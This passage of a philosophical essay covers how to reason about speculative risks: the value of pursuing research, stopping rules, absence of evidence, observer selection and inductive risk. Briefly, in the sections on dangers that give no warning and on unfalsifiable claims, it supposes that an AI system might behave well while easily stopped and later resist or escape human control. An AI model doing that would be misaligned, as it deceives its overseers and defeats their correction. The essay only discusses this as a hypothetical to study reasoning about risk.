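value of pursuing a project = expected gain in knowledge − cost

To find the expected gain, multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products.

Suppose hypothesis A has a 2 per cent chance of being true and costs 1 unit to test, while hypothesis B has a 40 per cent chance and costs 100 units. Both tests are conclusive. Discovering that either hypothesis is true would be worth 200 units, and for simplicity a negative result is worth nothing. The two projects are then worth

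A: 0.02 × 200 − 1 = 3

B: 0.4 × 200 − 100 = −20

A is worth testing and B isn't, although B is 20 times as likely to be true. Even if the tests missed half of all true hypotheses, halving the expected gains, A would still be worth testing.

The result depends on how much a discovery is worth. If it is worth 1,000 units, testing A would be worth 19 units and testing B would be worth 300, so a team that could run only one test should choose B. The two tests would be worth the same if a discovery were worth about 260 units.

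A team that can run both tests may still do better to start with A. Suppose engineers are looking for the single cause of a fault, which may be A, B or something else, and will stop testing when they find it. If they test A first, they spend 1 unit and have a 98 per cent chance of spending another 100 on B, an average of 99. If they test B first, they spend 100 units and have a 60 per cent chance of spending 1 more on A, an average of 100.6. With the resources needed to test B, they could also test 100 separate hypotheses like A and expect two of them to be true.

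In practice, as Fischer points out, nobody can measure knowledge and money in the same unit, and scientists often can't list all the possible results. The formula still helps with easy comparisons. If two projects would teach us the same amount, we should prefer the cheaper one. The formula also explains why scientists can reasonably work on a hypothesis with a 2 per cent chance of being true before one with a 40 per cent chance, which is hard to explain if they should work on whatever is most likely to be true.

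### Accepting a theory and working on it

The distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan, who drew it in 1977 to explain how science can change. A new theory has usually passed fewer tests than the old one, so if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory could catch up.

Fischer gives the example of stomach ulcers. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren first proposed that bacteria caused them, most research supported the view that acid did. It would have been unreasonable to accept the new theory at that point, but it was well worth pursuing. A theory can also be worth accepting but not worth pursuing, as happened when the mathematician David Hilbert solved the main problems in the theory of invariants so thoroughly that little was left to do.

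Achinstein's definition of pursuit includes making a hypothesis precise and testing its consequences without taking a view on its truth. This describes what scientists do in such cases, but it doesn't provide a way to choose which hypotheses deserve the effort. Laudan proposed pursuing whichever line of research is solving problems fastest. For example, John Dalton's atomic theory had serious difficulties early in the nineteenth century, but it quickly gave chemists new work to do in measuring atomic weights. Laudan's proposal doesn't help with a brand-new idea, which hasn't solved any problems because nobody has worked on it yet.

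Duerr and Fischer look at an idea's prospects instead. They estimate the benefits of pursuing it by asking what good qualities it would probably have once developed, such as accuracy or the ability to explain many different things. They estimate what pursuing it would require partly from how simple and familiar it is, since scientists can work more easily with such ideas. Continental drift did well on expected benefits. In the early twentieth century, Alfred Wegener's single assumption that the continents had once been joined promised to explain both their matching coastlines and the similar fossils found on different continents. In Duerr and Fischer's view, competent and impartial scientists have to weigh an idea's prospects by judgment rather than by calculating a score, and may reasonably disagree.

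It is unclear how well anyone can judge the prospects of research. Fischer describes work by the philosopher Jamie Shaw, who reports that reviewers' scores for papers and research proposals predict later success to some degree for periods under five years, but not for longer ones. This is a reason to fund speculative research in short stages.

### Judging the experiment as well as the idea

Fischer argues that philosophers have focused too much on promising theories and neglected promising experiments. An interesting hypothesis is of little use to researchers who can't test it. With current technology, for instance, physicists would need a collider about 10 million kilometres in size to study particles at energies where gravity matters.

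A good experiment picks out the effect clearly from background noise, measures it precisely and requires few doubtful assumptions to interpret. Equipment that can detect many different things also helps, because researchers may notice something they weren't looking for. Astronomers discovered pulsars in 1967 partly because their telescope's recorders could register unusually rapid changes.

The effort an experiment takes depends on experience as well as equipment. The engineer Stephen Myers compares two colliders that began operating around 1989. The one at Stanford was the first of its kind, and its operators took a long time to make it work well. The much larger one at CERN had a familiar circular design and soon outperformed it.

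Researchers learn something from the best experiments whatever the result. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, physicists had strong theoretical reasons to expect that it would find either the Higgs boson, a particle predicted in the 1960s, or something else new. Researchers can't always arrange this, but they can try to choose tests where a negative result is also informative. For a speculative danger, that might mean a test where a negative result would rule out the whole scenario.

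### The method applied to polywater

The polywater scenario illustrates how a hypothesis can guide inquiry. The first step is to state the danger precisely. A drop of polywater that touched ordinary water at everyday temperatures would turn it into more polywater, and the change would spread until no ordinary water was left.

The second step is to list the conditions that this requires:

1. Polywater is really a form of water, not water with something dissolved in it.
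2. It is more stable than ordinary water at everyday temperatures, as ice is below freezing. Otherwise it would tend to change back.
3. Contact with polywater makes ordinary water change, as an ice crystal can make very cold liquid water freeze.
4. The change continues outside the fine glass tubes in which chemists made polywater.

The third step is to work out what smaller effects each condition would have. If the first holds, chemical analysis of a sample should find almost only hydrogen and oxygen. If the second holds, a sample left in a sealed container should remain polywater. If the third holds, a speck of polywater sealed in with a little ordinary water should grow. If the fourth holds, the speck should also grow in other kinds of container.

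Some evidence was available without any new experiment. Chemists could make polywater only in tiny amounts. If it quickly converted any water it touched, they could have made as much as they liked by adding water to a drop.

Chemical analysis should come before any growth experiment, because it is safe, while a growth experiment would create a small version of the feared disaster. The philosophers Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa, whose work Fischer discusses, argue that scientists have a reason not to pursue a question if, for example, answering it would make animals suffer unnecessarily. The chance that a test could set off the catastrophe is a similar reason not to run it.

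Starting with the analysis is also cheaper. In an invented example, an analysis costs 1 unit and has a 90 per cent chance of showing that the first condition fails, while a growth experiment costs 20 units and has a 70 per cent chance of showing that the third fails. Either failure ends the inquiry. Starting with the analysis therefore costs 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 units on average, compared with 20 + 0.3 × 1 = 20.3 units for starting with the growth experiment. When chemists analysed real samples, they found impurities that explained the samples' strange properties, so the scenario failed at the first condition.

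The last step, which researchers should take before they start testing, is to set a rule for stopping. Fischer describes two good reasons to end an experiment. One is that the data have settled the question. Particle physicists, for example, announce a discovery when chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme only about three times in ten million. The other is that more work is no longer likely to be worth its cost. For polywater, the rule might have been:

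- Stop if three laboratories, using their own samples, find enough impurities to explain the results.
- Start again only if someone produces a sample that passes the analysis.
- If a sample does pass, don't attempt a growth experiment until independent experts have approved a way to contain it.

These steps don't work for every scenario. If simulators might shut down our world for reasons we can't guess, nobody can say what smaller effect to look for first. The expected gain from research is then close to zero, and by Peirce's economy of research the money would be better spent elsewhere, though this doesn't show that the scenario is false.

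### Decisions need probabilities

An official in 1969 who had to decide whether to restrict polywater research would have wanted to know how likely the disaster was. It would not have helped to hear from a philosopher that the hypothesis was an effective tool of inquiry, because a hypothesis can be an effective tool whether its chance of being true is one in three or one in a billion.

This is a serious objection to Dewey's version. Dewey could treat the official's question as an inquiry of its own, which might end in the judgement that the chance of disaster is below one in a million. Hickman reports that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach praised Dewey for recognising that inquiry into the world ends in probabilities instead of certainties. But the official would be giving a probability that the polywater hypothesis is true while chemists were still investigating it, when on Dewey's view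 it was neither true nor false.

The moderate version avoids this problem because the official can give the hypothesis a low credence while chemists work on it. The chemists need a credence too, since Fischer's formula includes the probability of each result. Fischer treats these probabilities as the scientists' own degrees of belief, which may differ.

It is still difficult to estimate the probability of a speculative risk when the estimate only guides research, but mistakes do less harm. If chemists give polywater a credence of 2 per cent when the evidence supports only 0.2 per cent, they may waste a week on an analysis. A government that made the same mistake might ban a useful technology. The analysis also gives everyone a better estimate for the next decision.

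The method still leaves open what to do while the research continues. NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon while it studied the rocks they brought back. Someone who proposes research as a response to a danger also has to say whether the activity that might cause it should go ahead in the meantime.

### Research that never ends

Research programmes can continue for a long time without finding what they set out to find. Fischer describes a possible example from particle physics. Many physicists expected the LHC to find evidence of supersymmetry, a theory on which each known particle has an undiscovered partner. One reason was naturalness, roughly the principle that a good theory shouldn't need its numbers adjusted with extreme precision. Naturalness made supersymmetry look promising, and supersymmetry could explain an apparent violation of it. Critics worry that physicists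 kept pursuing each idea because of the other, although experiments had confirmed neither.

By the time King wrote, one of the LHC's main experiments had ruled out certain supersymmetric particles up to masses of roughly 1 teraelectronvolt (TeV), about a thousand times the mass of a proton. An upgrade should extend the search beyond 1.5 TeV, but physicists doubt it will find new particles. Many now work on theories that are more complicated and explain less. King defends this, arguing that with no more powerful collider due for decades, it makes sense to try radically new ideas and theories that existing equipment can test.

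A calculation shows why it can be reasonable to keep searching after repeated failures. Suppose physicists think there is a 40 per cent chance that a certain particle exists, and that if it does, it is equally likely to be in any of four energy ranges. They search one range at a time and would certainly find the particle if it were in the range they were searching.

| Ranges searched without success | Chance that the particle exists | Chance that it is in the next range |
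|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% |

Each failure makes the particle less likely to exist but slightly raises the chance that the next search will find it. So if the fourth search costs no more than the first, it is at least as good an investment. The fourth failure should end the project. But if the physicists then decide that the particle might be in a fifth range, and later a sixth, they could keep searching indefinitely.

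The same thing could happen with a speculative danger. When a test finds no sign of it, supporters of the hypothesis can always say that the warning signs are fainter than they thought, or that the test was faulty. In the 1970s the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, and when other physicists failed to find them, he said they had done the experiment wrongly. Supporters and critics should therefore agree beforehand on which ranges to search and what counts as a competent test. One way to check the equipment is to see whether it detects something already well understood.

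Stopping whenever progress slows would be too strict. Duerr and Fischer point out that research on general relativity stagnated between about 1925 and 1955, when few physicists worked on it, and then revived spectacularly. Researchers can pause a programme without rejecting the idea, as long as it's clear what new evidence or equipment would justify resuming it.

The moderate version does not guarantee that researchers will set such rules or keep to them, and Munthe's observation that people find reasons never to finish applies to scientists too. But the moderate version does give them a reason to stop, because the expected gain falls as the unexplored possibilities run out. Dewey's test of effectiveness is easier to misuse, since a programme that keeps producing new techniques and publications can look effective even if the danger it studies has become very unlikely.

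### Credit that a scenario hasn't earned

When a university opens a centre to study a catastrophe, people may conclude that the catastrophe is likely. Journalists report that scientists are "investigating" it, and later writers cite the investigation as a reason for concern. This often worries critics of speculative risks more than the cost of the research does.

When scientists choose hypotheses because they are cheap to test, their decision to test one is no evidence for or against it, because they would have run the test whether or not it was true. If a laboratory tests 100 hypotheses that each have a 2 per cent chance of being true, about 98 of them will be false. Duerr and Fischer say that judging an idea worth pursuing does not confirm it. King quotes a similar conclusion from Allan Franklin, who studied physicists' search for a fifth fundamental force and found that a hypothesis can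 stimulate further work even among people who doubt both it and the evidence for it.

If scientists chose a hypothesis partly because they thought it plausible, outsiders can learn something about the scientists' opinion from that choice. But someone who has already taken that opinion into account shouldn't become still more confident in the hypothesis because the research received a grant.

Statisticians face the same problem when they explore large datasets for patterns. Fischer notes that this practice has a mixed reputation, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance. The philosopher Colin Klein defends it as a way to decide which experiments are worth doing. A pattern found this way is credible only if it appears again in new data.

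Researchers can reduce the confusion by saying why they chose a scenario. They could begin a report by saying that they give the scenario a 2 per cent chance of being true and tested it because the test took only a week. They should also publish negative results as prominently as they announced the project. Some readers will still remember only that scientists took the danger seriously, so the method has a social drawback that good reasoning can't entirely remove.

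That drawback doesn't make it unreasonable to pursue a hypothesis one doubts. The moderate version withstands all three objections if researchers state their credences and keep to a stopping rule. Dewey's version does not, because it leaves the official without a probability during the inquiry and prevents researchers from giving the most useful warning about many of the scenarios they study, that those scenarios are probably false.

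## Does missing evidence count against a scenario?

Whether missing evidence counts against a speculative scenario depends on how likely we would have been to see evidence by now if the danger were real. People who reject claims by default often treat a lack of evidence as a reason to think a scenario false, while their opponents reply that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Each side is right about some scenarios.

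### The argument from ignorance

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or that it is true because nobody has shown it to be false. In disputes about risk, for example, some people say a new collider must be safe because nobody has shown it to be dangerous, and others say it must be dangerous because nobody has shown it to be safe.

John Locke used the name in 1690 for a slightly different tactic. *Argument From IGNORANCE* quotes him describing how some debaters require an opponent to accept their proof "or to assign a better". Locke answered that an opponent's failure to think of a better argument doesn't make the debater right.

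Philosophers disagree about whether arguments from ignorance are ever good. According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), Douglas Walton considers some of them reasonable, while van Eemeren and Grootendorst consider them all fallacious. Hinton (2018) points out that people use the term for two things. One is a supposed proof, which always fails because a lack of evidence against a claim can't prove it true. The other is an argument that later evidence might overturn, which can be good or bad.

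To decide whether missing evidence counts against a claim, Walton asks whether we would have evidence if the claim were true, as Stephens (2011) explains in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. In a Sherlock Holmes story, a watchdog stays quiet on the night of a crime. Holmes concludes that the dog knew the culprit, because it would have barked at a stranger.

### How much silence counts

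Real dogs don't always bark at strangers, so Stephens restates the test in terms of probability. If a sign is more likely when a claim is true than when it is false, its absence counts against the claim, and we can calculate how much with Bayes' rule.

Suppose you give a danger a credence of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. If it were real, there would be an 80 per cent chance of a warning sign by now. If it weren't, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of something that looked like one. No sign has appeared. The probability of that is 0.2 if the danger is real and 0.95 if it isn't, so

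odds after the silence = 1/9 × (0.2 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.023

Your credence should fall to about 2.3 per cent.

Now suppose a real danger would have had only a 6 per cent chance of producing a sign. The probability of seeing no sign is then 0.94 if the danger is real and still 0.95 if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by 0.94 ÷ 0.95 hardly changes them, so your credence falls only to about 9.9 per cent.

Missing evidence counts against a scenario only if somebody has looked for it. If a drug company never checks for side effects, it won't find any, whether or not the drug is harmful. The same is true of a speculative danger that nobody has had the money to study.

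Background knowledge matters too. Missing tracks in the snow are normally evidence that no bear has visited a cabin. But Stephens imagines a friend staying there who likes to cover up bear tracks. Someone who knows this about the friend can't tell from the missing tracks whether a bear has visited.

Carl Sagan used the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" about intelligent life on other planets, and the US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld used it in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens thinks it is false in both cases. Astronomers had searched for signals and inspectors had searched for weapons, and they were more likely to find something if it was there than if it wasn't. Their failure was therefore some evidence that it wasn't there, though Stephens's argument doesn't show how strong that evidence was.

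The slogan's history illustrates the same point. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to a Victorian dispute about foreign boulders found in England. Henry Howorth suggested that Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors. He doubted that a glacier had carried them because he could find no moraine, the heap of debris a glacier leaves where it stops. A geologist replied in 1895 that there was a possible moraine, and that the lack of one wouldn't have ruled out a glacier. He quoted the slogan and credited it to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

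Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists thought that floating ice had carried boulders over land that was then under the sea. Bell answered that a sea at that level would have left traces "in innumerable localities all over the country", and hardly any had turned up. A sea leaves many kinds of trace over a wide area, so their absence is much stronger evidence than the absence of one heap of debris, which is easy to miss.

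Missing evidence counts for less when there was little chance of finding it, as is often the case with fossils. Palaeontologists once believed that the coelacanth, a large fish, had died out in the Cretaceous period, because they had found no later fossils. In 1938 someone caught one off South Africa. The missing fossils had been evidence of extinction, but much weaker evidence than people thought. According to Brewer, the philosopher Elliott Sober explains that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" survives, though strictly false, because when missing evidence makes only a small difference, it seems harmless to say that it makes none.

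### Dangers that give no warning

In some scenarios, we would see no warning signs until it was too late. A collider might run normally until the day it made a dangerous black hole. An AI system that was going to resist human control might behave well for as long as people could easily stop it. The probability of seeing a warning sign is then nearly the same whether the scenario is true or false (closer to 0.06 and 0.05 than to 0.8 and 0.05), so the lack of warning signs so far is little evidence against it.

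Missing evidence doesn't support a scenario either. In February 1942, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage on the West Coast was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that saboteurs were waiting for the right moment. But a lack of sabotage was almost certain if there were no saboteurs, and at most equally likely if saboteurs were waiting, unless they also prevented accidental fires that people might mistake for sabotage. The lack of sabotage therefore couldn't be evidence that saboteurs existed. The US government went on to intern about 120,000 people of Japanese descent.

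Proponents sometimes adopt the no-warning version of a scenario only after the warnings they expected have failed to appear. This is reasonable, but they have to lower their overall credence in the danger. Suppose they initially gave the danger a 10 per cent chance, with 8 per cent for a version that has an 80 per cent chance of producing a sign and 2 per cent for a silent version that produces none. False alarms again have a 5 per cent chance of appearing if there is no danger or the danger is silent. After a period with no signs, credence falls to 1.8 per cent in the first version and rises to 2.1 per cent in the silent one, for a total of about 3.9 per cent. The silent version is now the more likely of the two, but transferring the whole original 10 per cent to it would ignore the evidence.

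### Claims that nobody can refute

People may object that a scenario that predicts no warning could never be proved wrong. The investor Marc Andreessen has made this objection about AI risk. A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would conflict with it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this idea famous in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). He admired Einstein's theory of gravity because measurements of starlight during an eclipse could have refuted it, and complained that the theories of Freud and Adler seemed able to explain any human behaviour.

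Popper proposed falsifiability to separate empirical science from other kinds of thought, such as metaphysics, not to separate true claims from false ones. "Somewhere in the universe there is a blue mountain" is unfalsifiable, because nobody can search the whole universe, but it may well be true. So a critic who shows that a scenario is unfalsifiable has given a reason not to call it a scientific result, but hasn't shown that it won't happen.

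The claim that some AI system will one day escape human control has the same form as the claim about the mountain. Without a deadline, people could confirm it but never refute it. The claim that no AI system will ever escape human control can be refuted, but perhaps only by the disaster itself. Until then, an optimist and a pessimist who expect AI to develop in the same way will predict the same observations, so the complaint that a view cannot be tested applies equally to both. They can still compare the assumptions behind their views and ask which view needs more of them.

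This reply works less well for people who are nearly certain. An astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth next year can usually say where it will be in the sky tomorrow night. Similarly, a theory of AI good enough to justify 99 per cent confidence in disaster should normally yield other predictions that people can check sooner. If it yields none, the confidence must come from the prior or from the argument alone, and critics can fairly ask why either deserves so much trust. An optimist who is 99 per cent sure of a good outcome faces the same question.

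### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

The long history of life on Earth is weaker evidence that natural catastrophes are rare than it seems, because people can only find a past that allowed them to exist. Tegmark and Bostrom made the same point about colliders. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this *observer selection effect* leads scientists to underestimate the most destructive risks.

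Their example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people. Let P be the chance of such an eruption in a given period, and Q the chance that humans survive it. For people who are still alive afterwards, the probability that there was an eruption is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If an eruption has a probability P of 0.5, and people have a probability Q of 0.1 of surviving it, the chance that survivors have an eruption in their past is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 1 in 11. The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as the eruption becomes deadlier. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

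They raise the same objection to the cosmic-ray argument for collider safety, because nobody could have survived a decay of empty space. Their objection covers both the 1983 version by the physicists Hut and Rees and the version in the 2008 safety review for the Large Hadron Collider.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that they left out half of the evidence. If eruptions were as common and deadly as in the example, humans would probably have died out long ago. Our survival is therefore evidence that such eruptions are rare, and this cancels the bias exactly.

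Suppose geologists examine 22 periods, find two eruptions, and have to decide whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. As before, humans survive an eruption one time in ten.

- If the chance is 1 in 2, humans have only about a two in a million chance of surviving all 22 periods. If it is 1 in 11, they have about a 15 per cent chance. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by about 79,000 to 1.
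- Among worlds where humans do survive, a record of exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
- Dividing 79,000 by 15 leaves the evidence favouring the lower figure by about 5,000 to 1.

Two heads in 22 tosses would favour a coin that lands heads 1 time in 11 over a fair coin exactly that strongly. The geologists can read the record as they would a series of coin tosses.

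Thomas supports this with an imaginary Martian who studies the Earth and would exist whatever happened here. The Martian could have found a dead planet, so the selection effect doesn't apply, and a long record of survival is good evidence that the Earth is fairly safe. We humans have the same record, though we could not have seen a dead Earth. Thomas argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, whether or not we could have had different evidence.

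Some evidence is weak because of how it was selected. Suppose a researcher looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher picked people who were still alive. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the same diet and all of them had lived to 100, the result would be impressive. Thomas thinks our position is more like the second case, because nobody searched many planets for one with survivors and then gave us its history.

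Thomas acknowledges that the argument depends on whether one should match one's credence to a known chance before or after learning who one is, which is disputed. I see no need to settle that question here.

 Even philosophers who answer it differently can agree that a long record deserves more weight than a short one.

A short record without a disaster is weak evidence of safety because both low and fairly high risks could easily produce it. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated that surviving this long is about a million times more likely if the natural extinction risk is 1 in 100 million per year than if it is 7 in 100,000, and Thomas argues that observer selection doesn't weaken their result. Going about 80 years without a global nuclear war is only about twice as likely if the risk is 1 in 1,000 per year as if it is 1 in 100.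 An entirely new technology has no record at all, and the Earth's long history provides little evidence about its risk unless something similar has already happened naturally.

Where possible, scientists can avoid the dispute by using evidence from places where a catastrophe would not have killed us. Ćirković and colleagues mention distant galaxies, which show how often stars explode. The white dwarfs in the collider argument are also useful because people on Earth could have survived to see that such stars were missing.

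### Why worry collects on the risks that are hardest to study

Missing evidence can also affect which dangers people worry about most. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel thinks that someone who has just heard about a plausible threat to human survival may reasonably, at first, see about a 10 per cent chance that it is a major one. There is then about a 90 per cent chance that much better information would make them less worried.

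We have better information about some threats than others. Climate researchers can use tested models, records of past temperature changes, and precise concepts such as sea level. When Garfinkel wrote, the case for extinction from AI relied mostly on abstract arguments, loose analogies and the behaviour of systems that would probably be very different from later ones. Worry about the threats that people can study will usually fall, while worry about the others stays near 10 per cent.

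Garfinkel argues that it can be rational to stay worried about a risk even when you expect that better information would reassure you. Imagine two slot machines, each of which either always pays or never does. You can't see the payouts, so you give each a 10 per cent chance of being the paying kind. One has a model number, and when you phone the manufacturer you learn that it almost certainly never pays. The other has no markings. The unmarked machine is now the better bet, though it probably doesn't pay either. Your 10 per cent estimate already allows for the 90 per cent chance that you would learn it never pays. In the same way, a 10 per cent estimate of a risk already allows for a 90 per cent chance of good news and a 10 per cent chance of very bad news.

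The argument depends on there being few serious candidates. If researchers can settle five threats, each initially given a 10 per cent chance of being real, there is a 59 per cent chance that all five turn out to be minor, leaving an unsettled threat at the top of the list. With 50, there is a better than 99 per cent chance that at least one is real, and people should worry about that one instead of the unsettled threat. A commenter on the post suggests that unclear dangers might also remain at the top because society tends to stop activities once it knows they are dangerous.

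One objection is that a first reaction should be nearer 2 per cent than 10, because most vague worries come to nothing. That is a good objection for vague worries in general, but Garfinkel replies that the 10 per cent is only for the few most plausible threats. He would start below 1 per cent for something like the collapse of honeybee populations. Overpopulation might have deserved 10 per cent in the 1960s and 1970s, when many serious people feared it, although it turned out not to be a major threat to human survival. Starting at 2 per cent would make everyone less worried, but they would still end up worrying most about the risks they couldn't study.

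Garfinkel's argument therefore shows that AI's place at the top of some people's list of worries is poor evidence that AI is more dangerous than the threats below it, but not that those people are irrational. It also helps explain why estimates differ so much. Some people start near 50 per cent and look for evidence that would lower their estimate, while others start low and wait for arguments that would raise theirs. When there is little evidence, both groups stay close to where they started.

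### Saying in advance what one expects to see

Brewer thinks missing evidence can be useful even when nobody had much chance of finding it. For example, geologists disagree by billions of years about when the Earth's plates began to move. Rocks such as blueschist, which may form only when plates collide, are almost entirely missing from the record before about a billion years ago. Robert Stern takes this as evidence that the present episode of plate movement began around then. Geologists who favour an earlier date have to explain the gap. Perhaps erosion destroyed the blueschist, or perhaps the young Earth was too hot for it to form. Each explanation has consequences that geologists can check.

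Brewer concludes that scientists should treat the missing rocks as evidence of absence, because doing so starts these investigations. But scientists can pursue a hypothesis without accepting it, so they could investigate the gap just as well while giving it little weight as evidence. The useful part of Brewer's proposal is that both sides must state their assumptions about how traces form and survive.

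Before the evidence comes in, people who disagree about a speculative danger could name a sign, a date and a way of looking for it. Each would write down how likely the sign is if the danger is real and if it isn't. Suppose a sceptic and a proponent both put the chance that the danger is real at 10 per cent, and agree that the sign has a 5 per cent chance of appearing if it isn't. The sceptic thinks a real danger would have an 80 per cent chance of producing the sign, and the proponent thinks 6 per cent. If nothing appears, the sceptic should lower their estimate of the danger to 2.3 per cent and the proponent to 9.9 per cent. They would then know that they disagree about how the danger would develop, which they may be able to study separately.

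Writing the figures down also commits both sides to how they will revise their estimates if the sign does appear. The sceptic should then raise their estimate to 64 per cent, but the proponent only to about 12 per cent. A proponent who wants to treat a warning as confirmation has to accept beforehand that its absence would have counted against the danger.

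## Should the cost of error affect what one believes?

Two people can agree that a danger has a 2 per cent chance of being real and still disagree about whether to call it unreal. One may think 98 per cent is close enough to certainty, while the other may want more certainty because a mistake could kill thousands of people. The second person is letting the consequences of error affect the answer to what seems to be a question about evidence, and philosophers have argued for more than seventy years about whether that is legitimate.

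### Rudner's argument

The best-known argument in favour comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" is Latin for "as"). It has three premises:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
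3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense.

Rudner concludes that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If tests made each 99 per cent probable, a manufacturer could reasonably ship the buckles and hold back the drug. He also wonders how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

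Others had argued that scientists can't avoid values because they have to choose what to study and have feelings like everyone else. Rudner thought these arguments were too weak, because a critic can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science starts and that good scientists try to keep their feelings out of it. But he thought accepting a hypothesis is part of science itself.

In this argument, the seriousness of a mistake changes only how probable a hypothesis has to be before someone accepts it. It doesn't make the drug more likely to be poisonous, and both hypotheses still have a probability of 99 per cent. Philosophers now use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, together with the consequences of the error.

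### Judgements inside the dioxin studies

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists take inductive risks throughout a study, long before they accept or reject its main hypothesis. Her example is research on dioxin, a pollutant that causes cancer in laboratory animals. Toxicologists give rats dioxin for two years and compare their tumour counts with those of undosed rats. Regulators use the results to set exposure limits for people. Finding harm that isn't there (a false positive) will make the limits too strict, at industry's expense, while missing real harm (a false negative) will make them too loose, and people may fall ill.

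The toxicologists first have to choose a level of statistical significance, because some undosed rats get cancer too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 13 of 50 dosed rats have tumours, compared with 5 of 50 undosed rats. If dioxin had no effect, chance alone would produce an excess at least this large about 3 per cent of the time. At the usual 5 per cent level, the toxicologists would blame dioxin, but at a stricter 1 per cent level they wouldn't. The stricter level reduces false positives and increases false negatives. A larger study could reduce both, but Douglas reports that a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

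Pathologists then have to decide which growths are cancerous. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of female rats that became central to the regulation of dioxin. Other pathologists re-examined the liver slides in 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. Each of the three examinations produced a different tumour count. The seven experts in 1990 couldn't agree on how to classify some growths, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 review.

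Pathologists will miss some cancers if they call every doubtful growth harmless, and report some that don't exist if they call every one malignant. The usual safeguard is to hide which rats received the chemical. This stops the pathologists' wishes from influencing their diagnoses, and if doubtful growths are equally common in both groups, the errors roughly cancel out. But the two higher doses of dioxin had visibly damaged the rats' livers, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from heavily dosed animals, and most of the doubtful growths were on those slides.

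Finally, scientists have to interpret the results. Rats on the lowest dose didn't have significantly more cancer than undosed rats, so some scientists concluded that dioxin is harmless below a certain threshold. They could point out that 8 of the 9 cancerous livers at the middle dose also showed acute damage. If the damage caused the cancer, a dose too low to damage the liver might be safe.

Their critics replied that 50 rats are too few to show this. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in 100, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no extra tumours among the 50. The same effect in people would mean 10,000 extra cancers per million. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that didn't, such as the United States.

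At each stage, the scientists had to make a choice that the evidence didn't settle, and a mistake would harm other people. This is good evidence that inductive risk arises before the final verdict as well as in it, but weaker evidence that the scientists' own values had to settle each choice. The seven pathologists, for example, could have published how many of them thought each growth was cancerous and let regulators decide how to treat a vote of four to three.

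### Jeffrey: report the probability

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejects Rudner's first premise. He thinks scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide whether that is probable enough for their purposes.

Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. This makes it highly probable, though not certain, that the whole batch is safe. A doctor might find the remaining risk too high for a child, while a vet might find it acceptable for a pet monkey. If the laboratory accepts or rejects the batch for everyone, it will give at least one of them the wrong answer. Applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the monkey then goes without a vaccine that was good enough for it. The problem is worse for general scientific laws, since people rely on them for countless purposes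 and the consequences of a mistake differ each time.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 per cent has accepted another hypothesis, that this probability is correct. Jeffrey answers that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either. He admits that his view has serious difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. His view also doesn't resemble ordinary science, since textbooks on electromagnetism print Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.

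Douglas has since objected that Jeffrey's answer leads to an endless series of probabilities about probabilities. Henschen replies that in a well-run experiment the series ends after a few steps. *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) draws on Henschen's defence of Jeffrey. In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, MacGillivray (2019) adds that assessors can include their uncertainty about a probability in the probability itself and report one figure. *Probing the Improbable* similarly combines the risk stated in a safety report with the chance that the report is wrong.

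This answers the objection about an endless series well, but the single figure doesn't show how shaky the estimate is. MacGillivray therefore suggests that assessors also say how much they expect the estimate to change as new data arrive.

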